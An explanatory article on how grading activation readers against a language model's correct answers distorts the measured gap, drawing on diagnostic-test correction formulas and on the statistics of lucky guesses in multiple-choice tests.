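# Correct language model outputs that do not show the model represents the knowledge

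## Activation readers and the use of correct answers to grade them

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a capable model will probably continue correctly with "Sweden". It may do so because its training left it with the fact of Lindgren's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish and people with Swedish-sounding names are mostly born in Sweden. The output is the same word in both cases. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example.

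A correct answer does not guarantee that the model represents the fact, which matters to researchers who build activation readers. An activation reader is a tool that turns a model's internal state into a claim about what that state contains. One common way to test such a tool is to collect questions the model answers correctly and check whether the tool can find the answers in the internal state. Researchers who use this test assume that a tool has missed something if it fails to report the answer, but the internal state may not have contained it.

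### From prompt to answer

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's old vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation (some papers say "hidden state"). Qwen3-8B, a small open model used in many studies of activation readers, has 36 layers, so if the Lindgren prompt is seven tokens long, the model computes 252 activations while reading it. The model converts the last token's final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

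A model's weights are the numbers that training fixed, and they stay the same for every prompt. The model computes new activations for each prompt.

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, born in, Sweden) or (United States, currency, dollar). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. A model might write "Sweden" because it tends to do so after "was born in", whoever the subject is, or because it associates Lindgren with Sweden, as it might associate her with children's books, without linking Sweden to her birth. A fact is *represented* when the model's internal state carries it in a form tied to both its subject and its relation, which requires more than being ready to write the correct object.

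### Three kinds of reader

The simplest reader is the linear probe, which takes one activation $h$, computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, and outputs a score for a single property, such as "this person was born in Sweden". A researcher finds $w$ and $b$ by training on activations whose correct labels are known. The Sweden probe gives no score for Norway or for Lindgren's profession, because each property needs its own probe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes this narrowness in its account of activation readers, but adds that such a simple tool is more likely to extract only what the activation already contains and takes very little compute to run.

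An activation oracle is itself a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give theirs a prompt with a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, which for Lindgren might be "In which country was this person born?". At each placeholder they add an activation $v$ from the target model (the model under study) to the oracle's own activation $h$:

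$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling preserves the direction of $v$ but not its length. The oracle then writes an answer in English. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a passage, and requests to predict the text just before or after the activation. In Patchscopes, which doesn't involve such training, researchers insert the activation into an ordinary copy of the model and read what it writes.

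Nobody puts a question to a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two models, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer takes in one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The pair train together to make the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ close to the original $h$, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

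$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect rebuilding scores 1; the autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. This is a comparison of vectors, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, so it leaves open whether the claims in the description are true. Often some of them are not. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a particular king who appears nowhere in it.

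### Why a reader needs an answer key

An oracle or an autoencoder writes something for any activation it receives. Karvonen and colleagues list this among the limits of their oracle, which never learned to express doubt and so frequently answers even when its confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt to fix the problem, which reduced the number of invented answers but did not eliminate them. Invented answers are as fluent as the oracle's other answers, so a grader has to compare what it writes with something else.

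An oracle's answer can be factually correct even when the target model does not represent that fact. Suppose an oracle receives the activations from the Lindgren prompt and answers "Sweden". The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the target model, so it has its own store of facts about authors. It may have recovered the name from the activations and supplied the birthplace itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility on six categories of fact. A reader trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.64. The same model also averaged 0.64 when given only the prompt text and the question. The trained reader may still have used the activations, but the test could not have detected it if the reader had ignored them. Anthropic describes a related worry. A model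 may have registered several clues about a user without combining them, and an oracle trained to predict demographics may combine them itself and report that the user is Irish. Even if the user is Irish, the report is wrong about the model, which had not drawn that conclusion.

So the grader needs to know the target model's internal state, and there is no answer key for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who wanted to know whether their autoencoder could detect when a model suspected it was being tested, concede that the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. This makes it hard to mark even an implausible description as wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The model's computation is unlikely to involve dogs, but the researchers cannot rule it out, so they do not call the description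 false.

Researchers can get around this problem by planting the information through training. Karvonen and colleagues use models trained to play Taboo, in which each model gives hints about one secret word without writing it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, chose the same game because every sample has an exact answer, so grading requires no judgment. But each secret needs a separate round of training, and their set has 20 words. We also learn little from planted secrets about the facts a model picked up from its ordinary training text, which is where it would have learned Lindgren's birthplace.

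For those facts, the obvious test is to ask the model. If it answers "Sweden", the researcher marks the fact as known, and that mark is a behavioral label. These labels are easy to collect, require no access to the model's internals, and do not depend on the reader under test. A reasonable argument for them is that the prompt does not mention Sweden and there are close to two hundred countries, so a model that names the right one must have got the information from somewhere. Researchers were using correct answers this way before activation oracles existed. Saynova and colleagues note that influential studies of how models recall facts looked only at correct predictions and assumed recall for all of them. A widely used collection of 1,209 "known" facts is a list of prompts that an early model, GPT-2 XL, completed correctly. Karvonen and colleagues likewise questioned their target models about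 a set of invented people before testing whether an oracle could read the same details from the activations.

Labels based on a model's answers can be wrong in both directions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. Under almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the information is missing from the activations. A model can also answer correctly without representing the fact, which is harder to spot because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

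### Stored, present and used

"The model knows that Lindgren was born in Sweden" could mean at least three things, and people are tempted to infer all of them from a correct answer.

Saying that a model knows a fact could mean that the fact is stored in its weights and that a suitable prompt would elicit it. This is a claim about the model as a whole, so it can be true even while the model is processing unrelated text, such as a recipe.

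It could mean that the fact is present in the activations the researcher gives to the activation reader. That depends on the token and the layer. These models read from left to right, so the activation at "Astrid" cannot depend on "Lindgren" and can represent the author only as one of many possible Astrids. The choice of layer can also make a large difference. Torrielli and colleagues found that their oracle for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model named the secret word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model's layers and 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through, though the weights held the word in both cases. These figures depend on both what the layer contains and what the oracle can extract from it, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two. Position has a similar effect. Bazzani and Mossing found that autoencoder descriptions mention the Taboo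 word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else.

It could also mean that the model used the fact to answer. A model might have Lindgren's birthplace in its weights, or even in its activations, and still write "Sweden" because of the name. To test for use, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. The autoencoder's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to say "mouse" and converted the edit into a change to the activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This is decent evidence that the plan had some influence on the output, but the failures are hard to interpret because the plan may also be represented in layers and tokens that the edit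 did not change.

An activation reader can only report what is present in the activations, so the answer key should record what is present there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what leaks into a model's behavior, what can be decoded from its activations, and what the oracle writes. A behavioral label records only the model's output. Inferring that a fact was present because the model wrote "Sweden" assumes that the model wrote it because it recalled the fact and that the recall left a trace in the activations being read, and either assumption can be false.

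At the last token before the model writes "Sweden", the activation must contain something that makes "Sweden" likely, however the model arrived at it. An activation reader can detect this and name the country. Its answer will match the key, even though it has detected only the model's next word rather than a fact about where Lindgren was born.

### Right answers without the fact

A model can answer "Sweden" in at least four ways without representing the fact that Lindgren was born there. It can make a lucky guess, with nothing in the model favoring one plausible country over another. It can use a surface heuristic based on the wording of the prompt, in this case the sound of the name. It can repeat a sentence memorized word for word from training, without representing the link between Lindgren and her birthplace in a form that would survive rewording. It can also pick Sweden from a list with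 Japan, Brazil and Kenya by ruling out the other three.

Each of these earns the same behavioral label as genuine recall. Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why information might be missing from an autoencoder's descriptions: the activations do not contain it, training did not reward reporting it, or the autoencoder has not yet learned to report it. Only the last two are shortcomings of the reader or its training, but grading against correct answers counts all three against the reader, and so can make it look worse than it is. For example, if a model answers "Sweden" from the sound of the name alone and the reader accurately reports "a Scandinavian-sounding name", the grader records a miss because the answer key is "born in Sweden".

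## How unrepresented facts distort a reader's measured gap

Suppose a target model answers 1,000 questions correctly and a researcher uses those answers to score an activation reader. The reader reports 575 of them, so it seems to miss 42.5% of what the model knows. But if 300 of the model's answers came from sources such as guesses and name-based heuristics, the reader may be missing only 20% of the other 700.

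The arithmetic needs three quantities. Let $g$ be the share of correct answers whose fact is not represented. A fact counts as represented here only if it is present in the activations the reader receives. Let $s$ be the reader's hit rate on represented facts and $f$ its hit rate on unrepresented ones, where a hit means that the grader finds the expected answer in the reader's output. The overall hit rate is

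$$h = (1-g)s + gf$$

The apparent gap is $1-h$, and the true gap is $1-s$.

In the example, the model does not represent 30% of the 1,000 facts ($g = 0.3$). The reader reports 80% of the 700 represented facts ($s = 0.8$), which gives 560 hits. It also matches the key on 5% of the other 300 ($f = 0.05$), which gives 15 more. Of the 425 misses, 285 are on facts the model does not represent.

Even a perfect reader, with $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, has an apparent gap of $g$, or 30%, on this key. A developer can get the gap below that only by raising $f$, which means getting the reader to report facts that the activations do not contain.

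### Readers that share the model's heuristics

The apparent gap can also be too small. An oracle that is a fine-tuned copy of the target model probably associates Swedish-sounding names with Sweden too, so when the target model answers "Sweden" from the name alone, the oracle may do the same and match the key. If $f$ is 0.9 for such a reader and the rest of the example is unchanged, the reader matches the key on 270 of the unrepresented facts, for a total of 830 matches. The apparent gap is then 17%, below the true gap of 20%.

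Subtracting the true gap from the apparent one gives the condition:

$$(1-h) - (1-s) = g(s-f)$$

Unrepresented facts inflate the gap when $f$ is below $s$ and shrink it when $f$ is above $s$. When $f$ equals $s$, they have no effect on the gap, however large $g$ is.

The possible error from a contaminated key depends on how good the reader is, and poor readers can be overrated the most. At $g = 0.3$, the key can understate the performance of a reader with $s = 0.8$ by up to 24 percentage points or overstate it by up to 6. For a reader with $s = 0.2$, these limits are reversed.

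Researchers who evaluate classifiers know this pattern. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that errors in the reference labels commonly make a classifier look worse when its own errors are independent of them, and can make it look better when the errors are strongly correlated. It adds that independence is especially hard to assume when the classifier and the reference labels are based on the same process.

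### The same problem in medical testing

The formula for $h$ comes from medicine. Doctors evaluate a new diagnostic test against a reference test for the same disease, and the reference test makes mistakes. Sherwin (2022) took up this problem in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* because earlier researchers had graded a brain scan for a form of dementia against imperfect clinical criteria.

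A test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Having the disease corresponds to the fact being represented, the reference test to the model's correct answer, and the new test to the activation reader. Then $s$ is the reader's sensitivity, $f$ is one minus its specificity, and Sherwin's equation for apparent sensitivity is the equation for $h$.

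In Sherwin's worked example, the reference test marks 50 patients as sick and the new test flags 38 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.76. But the reference has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, which implies that about 10 of the 50 are healthy. The new test's corrected sensitivity is 0.91. Others had published equivalent corrections before Sherwin. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) gave a related one, now called the Rogan–Gladen correction, for the share of a population that has a disease.

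Sherwin's study design includes patients who tested negative on the reference test. Their results give him a second equation, which he uses to find the new test's specificity. In a reader evaluation, a researcher who keeps only the questions the model answered correctly has no such equation and must find $f$ some other way.

Sherwin also assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently, which he considers reasonable if they work by different mechanisms, but a target model and a fine-tuned copy of it hardly differ in mechanism. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues simulated correlated errors and found that the standard corrections performed poorly unless the correlation was close to zero.

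The equation for $h$ holds even when the errors are correlated, because it defines $f$ only on questions the model answered correctly without representing the fact. Measuring $f$ on other questions can give a misleading value. On questions the model got wrong, a shared heuristic will often lead the model and the reader to the same wrong answer, so the reader rarely matches the truth and $f$ looks tiny, even though the same heuristic makes $f$ large on the questions the model got right.

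### Correcting the hit rate

Solving for $s$ gives the correction:

$$s = \frac{h - gf}{1-g}$$

For the first reader this is $(0.575 - 0.015)/0.7 = 0.8$, and for the heuristic-sharing reader it is $(0.83 - 0.27)/0.7 = 0.8$. The two readers have the same true gap, although their apparent gaps differ by more than 25 points.

The correction is only as good as the estimate of $g$. With $h = 0.575$ and $f = 0.05$, the result moves a lot:

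| Assumed $g$ | Corrected hit rate $s$ | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.575 | 42.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 36.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.706 | 29.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.800 | 20.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.925 | 7.5% |
| 0.45 | 1.005 | impossible |

The last row is useful. No hit rate can exceed 1, so $g$ can be at most $(1-h)/(1-f)$, which is about 0.447 here. A researcher who knows $h$ and $f$ therefore gets a ceiling on $g$ for free, though seldom a tight one. (With a small sample, an impossible value can also come from noise.)

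A researcher who cannot determine $g$ can publish the whole table of results across its plausible values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, could not measure how reliable its radiologists' consensus was, so it recomputed the software's accuracy for a grid of plausible error rates in that consensus. It also drew error rates at random, discarded draws that implied negative numbers of patients, and treated the share of remaining draws as evidence of whether its assumptions fitted the data.

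### Estimating $f$

To measure $f$, a researcher needs cases in which the fact is certainly missing, and one way to get them is to invent the subjects. Suppose the subject is an invented novelist with a Swedish-sounding name, and the target model outputs "Sweden" as her birthplace. Nobody has ever written where she was born, so the model does not have this fact. If the reader also produces "Sweden" from the activations, the match counts toward $f$. This rate can be substantial. Li and colleagues taught readers about invented people whom the target model had never encountered, and the readers scored between 0.12 and 0.50 on questions where a faithful reader would have scored 0.

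Tests with invented subjects can measure how often a reader matches answers that came from guesses and heuristics, but not answers that came from memorized strings, because no training text mentions the subjects.

The other way is to remove the activations and measure how often the reader is still right. In the secret-word game of Torrielli and colleagues, the oracle's input without activations would be identical for all 20 words, so the oracle could be right at most one time in twenty, which gives a value like 0.05. This baseline will usually be too low for ordinary facts, because it includes the answers the reader gives by default but not those it can infer from its own knowledge once the activations supply the subject's name. A text-only baseline, in which a model gets the prompt but no activations, accounts for part of the difference.

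Whichever method the researcher uses, the estimate has to come from the same layer and token as the main evaluation. At the last token before the answer, a reader that only detects the model's next word will match the answer key almost as often for guesses as for real facts, so $f$ may be close to $s$. It could be much lower at the last token of the name.

### Why $g$ is harder to estimate

The same method does not work for $g$. An invented novelist can show how a reader behaves when a fact is missing, but not how many of the 1,000 correct answers about real people the model gave without representing the fact.

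In other fields, researchers learn a reference's error rate by checking a sample against something better. In AI evaluation, for example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review items were similar, compared its judgments with known labels on 164 pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the rest. Nobody can look at a sample of activations and label which ones contain the birthplace. A linear probe might help, but it is also an activation reader and misses some facts too.

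It would help to know how often the model is right without the fact. Call this rate $c$, let $\pi$ be the share of all questions (including those the model gets wrong) whose fact is represented, and assume for simplicity that the model always answers correctly when it has the fact. Then

$$g = \frac{c(1-\pi)}{\pi + c(1-\pi)}$$

In a multiple-choice test, the number of options gives a first estimate of $c$. But $g$ also depends on $\pi$, so the same guessing rate distorts the measured gap a little on easy questions and a lot on hard ones.

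Adding more readers does not solve the problem by itself, because each one adds another unknown $s$ along with its measured hit rate. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues point to latent class models for cases where their corrections fail. These models treat the truth as unobserved and infer it from how the tests agree, but the researcher has to make assumptions about how the tests' errors are related, and activation readers trained on the same model are likely to share some errors.

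### When facts differ in difficulty

So far $s$ has been a single number, but some represented facts are easier to read than others. In the secret-word game, Torrielli and colleagues found that accuracy differed by an order of magnitude between words.

The correction still recovers the right average for the whole key, but it fails when a researcher estimates $g$ or $f$ on one kind of fact and applies the estimate to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists the same limitation, which is that the correction assumes the judge's error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

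Cleaning the key can also change the true gap, which is easy to misread as a change in the reader. Suppose half of the 1,000 correct answers concern famous people and half concern obscure ones. The model represents 450 of the first group and 250 of the second, and the reader reports 90% of those 450 and 62% of those 250, so $s$ is 0.8 overall, as before. If a researcher drops the obscure half because they suspect it is full of guesses, $g$ falls from 0.3 to 0.1, as intended. But the true gap also falls, from 20% to 10%, because the reader always did better on the famous half.

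Difficulty can distort the score even if every correct answer rests on a represented fact. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example in which the reference test finds only half of the sick patients but never flags a healthy one. The new test finds 80% of all sick patients, but if the two tests tend to catch the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, it appears to find 96%. Something similar could happen if the facts a model represents most clearly are both easier for it to answer correctly and easier for a reader to find. The formula doesn't account for this, because its $s$ covers only the represented facts on the key, and the key leaves out facts that the model represents but fails to state.

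### Causes of a miss

A reader can fail to match a correct answer because the model's weights never contained the fact, in which case the mismatch doesn't indicate a flaw in the reader. The previous sections have mostly assumed this case.

The model's weights may hold a fact that is missing from the activations the researcher chose. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from three depths but ran their main evaluations on one, halfway through the model. Bazzani and Mossing found six secret words that their autoencoder recovered more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. The number of tokens also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 given only the final token's activation and 2.10 given the last 50. The second score was also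 higher than that of a model answering from the full text. These misses should be attributed to the researcher's choice of activations, unless choosing them is part of the tool under test. They count toward $g$ in the formula.

If the fact is present in the activations and the reader does not report it, the error lies in the reader. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes a clear case. Oracles trained on activations from a model with a particular secret word could name that word only 35% of the time. An oracle trained on the ordinary model named it 94% of the time from the same kind of activations, so the information was evidently there.

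Sometimes the information reaches the oracle's output probabilities but not its written answer. Torrielli and colleagues raised accuracy on Qwen3-8B from 41% to 65% by having the oracle score the 20 candidate words instead of writing freely. When it wrote freely, it often produced words like "secret" or "password". On a yes/no task about flattery, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle of Karvonen and colleagues was right half the time, no better than chance, because it kept answering "No". Yet its probability of "Yes" was higher for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time. For a user who sees only the written answer, these are still the reader's misses, but the fix is to extract the answer differently rather than to build a better reader.

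It is often hard to tell whether a fact is absent from the activations or is present but the reader fails to report it. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores during training. Recovery of secret words kept improving for most of training, so earlier autoencoders had been missing information that was present. Scores for a blogger's age stopped improving early and did not respond to changes in the training recipe, so the researchers suspected that the activations contained little about age. The early plateau is weaker evidence, because a reader that cannot learn to extract the information would also stop improving.

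Finally, the grader may reject the wording of an answer that does report the fact. The 35% above required the exact word, and the figure rose to 51% when a language model judged the answers and accepted close clues and associates. Not all of those 16 points are grading mistakes, because a related word is not always the answer. Looser grading can also raise $f$. For example, Li and colleagues counted a Patchscopes answer as correct if it appeared in any of several outputs, one for each layer of the reader, which makes a match by chance more likely.

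Wrongly rejected answers count toward $1-s$, so even the true gap can overstate the reader's errors. If the grader had wrongly rejected the first reader's answers for 35 of the 140 represented facts counted as missed, the reader's own errors would account for a gap of 15%, not 20%.

### Comparing readers and comparing target models

Many researchers care less about the exact gap than about which reader is better. If two readers, A and B, receive the same activations and face the same key and grader, $g$ is the same for both, and their hit rates differ by

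$$h_A - h_B = (1-g)(s_A - s_B) + g(f_A - f_B)$$

If the two readers have the same value of $f$, the second term is zero. The unrepresented facts then shrink the difference between the readers, but the better one still scores higher, so the comparison is fair even if $g$ is unknown.

A large difference in $f$ can reverse the order of two readers. With $g = 0.3$, reader A with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$ scores 57.5%. Reader B misses more of the represented facts ($s = 0.7$) but shares the model's heuristics ($f = 0.9$), so it scores 76%. This is a risk when one reader is a linear probe and the other is a language model with its own store of facts.

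The distortion is worse in comparisons between target models, because $g$ changes with the model. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each is right a quarter of the time when it lacks the fact. The stronger model represents 800 of the facts and gets 50 more answers right without them, so its key has 850 entries and $g$ is about 0.06. The weaker model represents 200 and gets another 200 right without them, so its key has 400 entries and $g$ is 0.5. A reader with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$ on both models has an apparent gap of 24% on the stronger one and 57.5% on the weaker one. A researcher might conclude that the weaker model's activations are much harder to read, even though the reader misses a fifth of the represented facts in each model.

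The choice of layer adds to the problem. Torrielli and colleagues got their best results a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3.6-27B, so reading every model at its midpoint would put some at a disadvantage. Bazzani and Mossing warn that their tests will not always transfer to other models, because the tests depend on what each model can reliably report. Keeping only the questions that both models answered correctly is not enough either, because one model may have recalled an answer that the other guessed.

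## Chance-level correct answers in multiple-choice tests

A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time on average. A researcher can use that rate and a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test to estimate how many of its correct answers were guesses.

### The know-or-guess model

Suppose each question has $k$ options. The model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and gets all of those right. On the rest it guesses, with every option equally likely. Its accuracy is then

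$$p = K + \frac{1-K}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Lucky guesses make up $(1-K)/k$ of all the questions, so their share of the correct answers is

$$g = \frac{1-K}{kp}$$

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. The share of questions it knows is $K = (0.40 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$, or 200 questions. It guesses on the other 800 and should get about a quarter of them right, so about 200 of its 400 correct answers are guesses.

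The wrong answers alone give the same result. On four options, three guesses fail for each one that succeeds, so 600 wrong answers imply about 200 lucky ones. In general, $g = (1-p)/((k-1)p)$, which rises quickly as the model knows less:

| Accuracy on four options | Share known, $K$ | Share of correct answers that are guesses, $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 2% |
| 85% | 80% | 6% |
| 70% | 60% | 14% |
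| 55% | 40% | 27% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 32.5% | 10% | 69% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% |

More options help. If the model had scored 40% on questions with ten options, only a sixth of its correct answers would be guesses.

The estimate depends on the assumption that every wrong answer is a failed guess. A model can also answer wrongly because it has learned a false belief, and such errors don't imply any lucky guesses. If false beliefs caused 300 of the 600 wrong answers, the other 300 would imply only 100 lucky guesses, and $g$ would be 25% instead of 50%. The estimate is too low if the model can exclude some wrong options before guessing, because its guesses then succeed more often than $1/k$ of the time.

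### Above chance on the test, unknown on the item

A researcher can check whether a model is doing better than chance with a binomial test. If the model guesses on all $n$ questions, the probability of $x$ or more correct answers is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{j=x}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{j} \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-j}$$

A language model that guesses at random on all 100 questions of a four-option test has a probability of about 0.0007 of getting at least 40 right. A researcher who sees a score of 40 can therefore safely conclude that the model did not guess on every question. But if the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, an estimated 20 of the 40 correct answers were still lucky guesses, and the test does not identify which 20. A correct answer picked at random from the 40 has even odds of being a guess.

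With enough questions, even a model that knows very few of the answers will get a statistically significant score, but most of its correct answers will still be guesses. For example, a model that scores 27% on 10,000 four-option questions is almost certainly above chance, because a pure guesser would score that high less than once in 100,000 attempts. Yet $K$ is under 3%, and about 90% of the correct answers are guesses.

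More questions make the estimate of $g$ more precise. If accuracy is 40% on 100 questions, sampling error gives a range for $g$ of about 34% to 76%. With 1,000 questions, the range is 44% to 57%.

### The best of many prompts

Researchers often try several prompts and keep the one that gets the most correct answers. This makes the usual chance baseline too low, because the best of many guessers will beat $1/k$ by luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, proposed comparing the best of $t$ prompts with the best of $t$ random guessers. If $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution for one guesser, the probability that the best of $t$ guessers gets at least $x$ right is

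$$P(X_{\max} \ge x) = 1 - F(x-1)^t$$

On 100 questions with two options each, the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average. A researcher who put that score into the know-or-guess formula would conclude that the guesser knew 15% of the answers. On a longer test of 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best one to average 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each on 16 tasks, using up to 200 prompts that differed in their worked examples. They ran 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. The best prompt beat plain chance in 255 combinations, but 56 of those results (22%) did not beat the stronger baseline. Four tasks account for 44 of the 56, and half the tasks had no such case, so the correction matters mostly where models are close to guessing. The baseline is probably a little strict because it treats the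 guessers as independent. Two prompts given to the same model tend to produce similar answers, so the best score is less likely to be high by luck.

A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt using one set of questions and building the answer key from another. The baseline is then $1/k$ again.

Marking a fact as known if *any* of the prompts produces the right answer is much worse. If a model guesses independently among four options on ten prompts, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%, so almost every fact the model lacks would be marked as known.

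### Asking the same question ten times

Asking a model the same question repeatedly seems to be a way to check whether its correct answer was a guess. A model that guesses at random among five options each time has a probability of $(1/5)^{10}$, about 1 in 10 million, of answering correctly ten times out of ten, and a probability of 0.006 of answering correctly six or more times.

These figures hold only if the model makes a fresh guess each time, and often it doesn't. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so ten repeats of one prompt amount to a single trial. A guess that is right once will be right all ten times, so the probability of a perfect score is 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 10 million.

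A higher temperature helps only if the model's probabilities are spread over the options. A model that lacks the fact but gives one option a probability of 97% will choose that option ten times in a row 74% of the time.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran this kind of test on 26 models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the size that many studies of activation readers use. They asked every question ten times at each of three temperatures and counted an answer as consistent if the model gave the same letter at least nine times. One of their benchmarks was MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question. At the lowest temperature, small models were usually consistent on 50% to 80% of questions, and the larger models on more than 95%.

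Many of the consistent answers were wrong. Random guessing would produce nine or ten identical answers on only about 1 question in 8,500, so something other than fresh guessing was behind them. Some may reflect false beliefs. Others may be frozen guesses, where the model has no real information but leans the same way every time. If all of them were frozen guesses, equally likely to land on any option, then one consistent correct answer would be luck for every three consistent wrong ones. The last two columns below apply this reasoning to the results of Pinhanez and colleagues:

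| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Guesses among all correct answers | Guesses among consistent correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 21% | 5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 41% | 33% | 35% | 27% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 24% | 10% | 38% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 8% | 8% |
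| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 8% | 7% |

On these assumptions, repetition at low temperature removes only some of the guesses. A higher temperature removes far more guesses from the two small models' keys, but it also makes the keys much smaller. Repetition has almost no effect for Llama 3.3 70B, because the model gives nearly the same answers every time, whether they are right or wrong.

The results were worse on MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. At the lowest temperature, the medical model BioMistral 7B was consistently right on 25% of questions and consistently wrong on 49%. By the same reasoning, about half of its consistently correct answers would be lucky.

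Pinhanez and colleagues also calculate that a model needs a success rate above 0.9999 to get ten out of ten. It needs that rate to do so almost every time, but a much less reliable model will still do so sometimes. For example, a model that answers each of 1,000 questions ten times, and is right 80% of the time on each, would get all ten answers right on about 107 questions.

### Favored letters and positions

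A model may repeat the same guess because it tends to choose a particular letter or position. If the correct options are spread evenly over four letters, a model that answers "B" whenever it doesn't know the answer will be right on a quarter of the questions it doesn't know. It will get those same questions right each time the researcher repeats them.

If the options are shuffled before each repeat, a model that always answers "B" gets a perfect score only if the correct option lands on B in all ten shuffles. With four options, the probability of this is about 1 in a million. Shuffling also makes repetition useful at temperature zero, because it changes the prompt. Pinhanez and colleagues never shuffled the options, so letter preferences may explain some of the consistent answers they found.

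But shuffling the options does not remove a preference for an option's content. A model that favors "Sweden" for no good reason will choose it in any position.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured position preferences directly. They sent each model prompts with no meaningful question and options made of random letters, and counted how often it chose each position. If $p_i$ is the share of choices that went to position $i$, their method puts the correct answer there with probability proportional to $1/p_i$. The chance of hitting the correct answer through position preference alone is then

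$$\ell = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options. For a model that chooses four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, $\ell$ is 0.19.

Ordinary shuffling of the options already makes the chance of guessing correctly exactly $1/n$, whatever positions the model prefers. The method of Jeong and colleagues pushes that chance below $1/n$, so a researcher who used $1/n$ as the chance rate would subtract too much. They also claim that any accuracy above $1/n$ must come from understanding the content. That is true only if the model's position preference is the same on real questions as on empty ones, and if nothing in the wording of the options gives the answer away.

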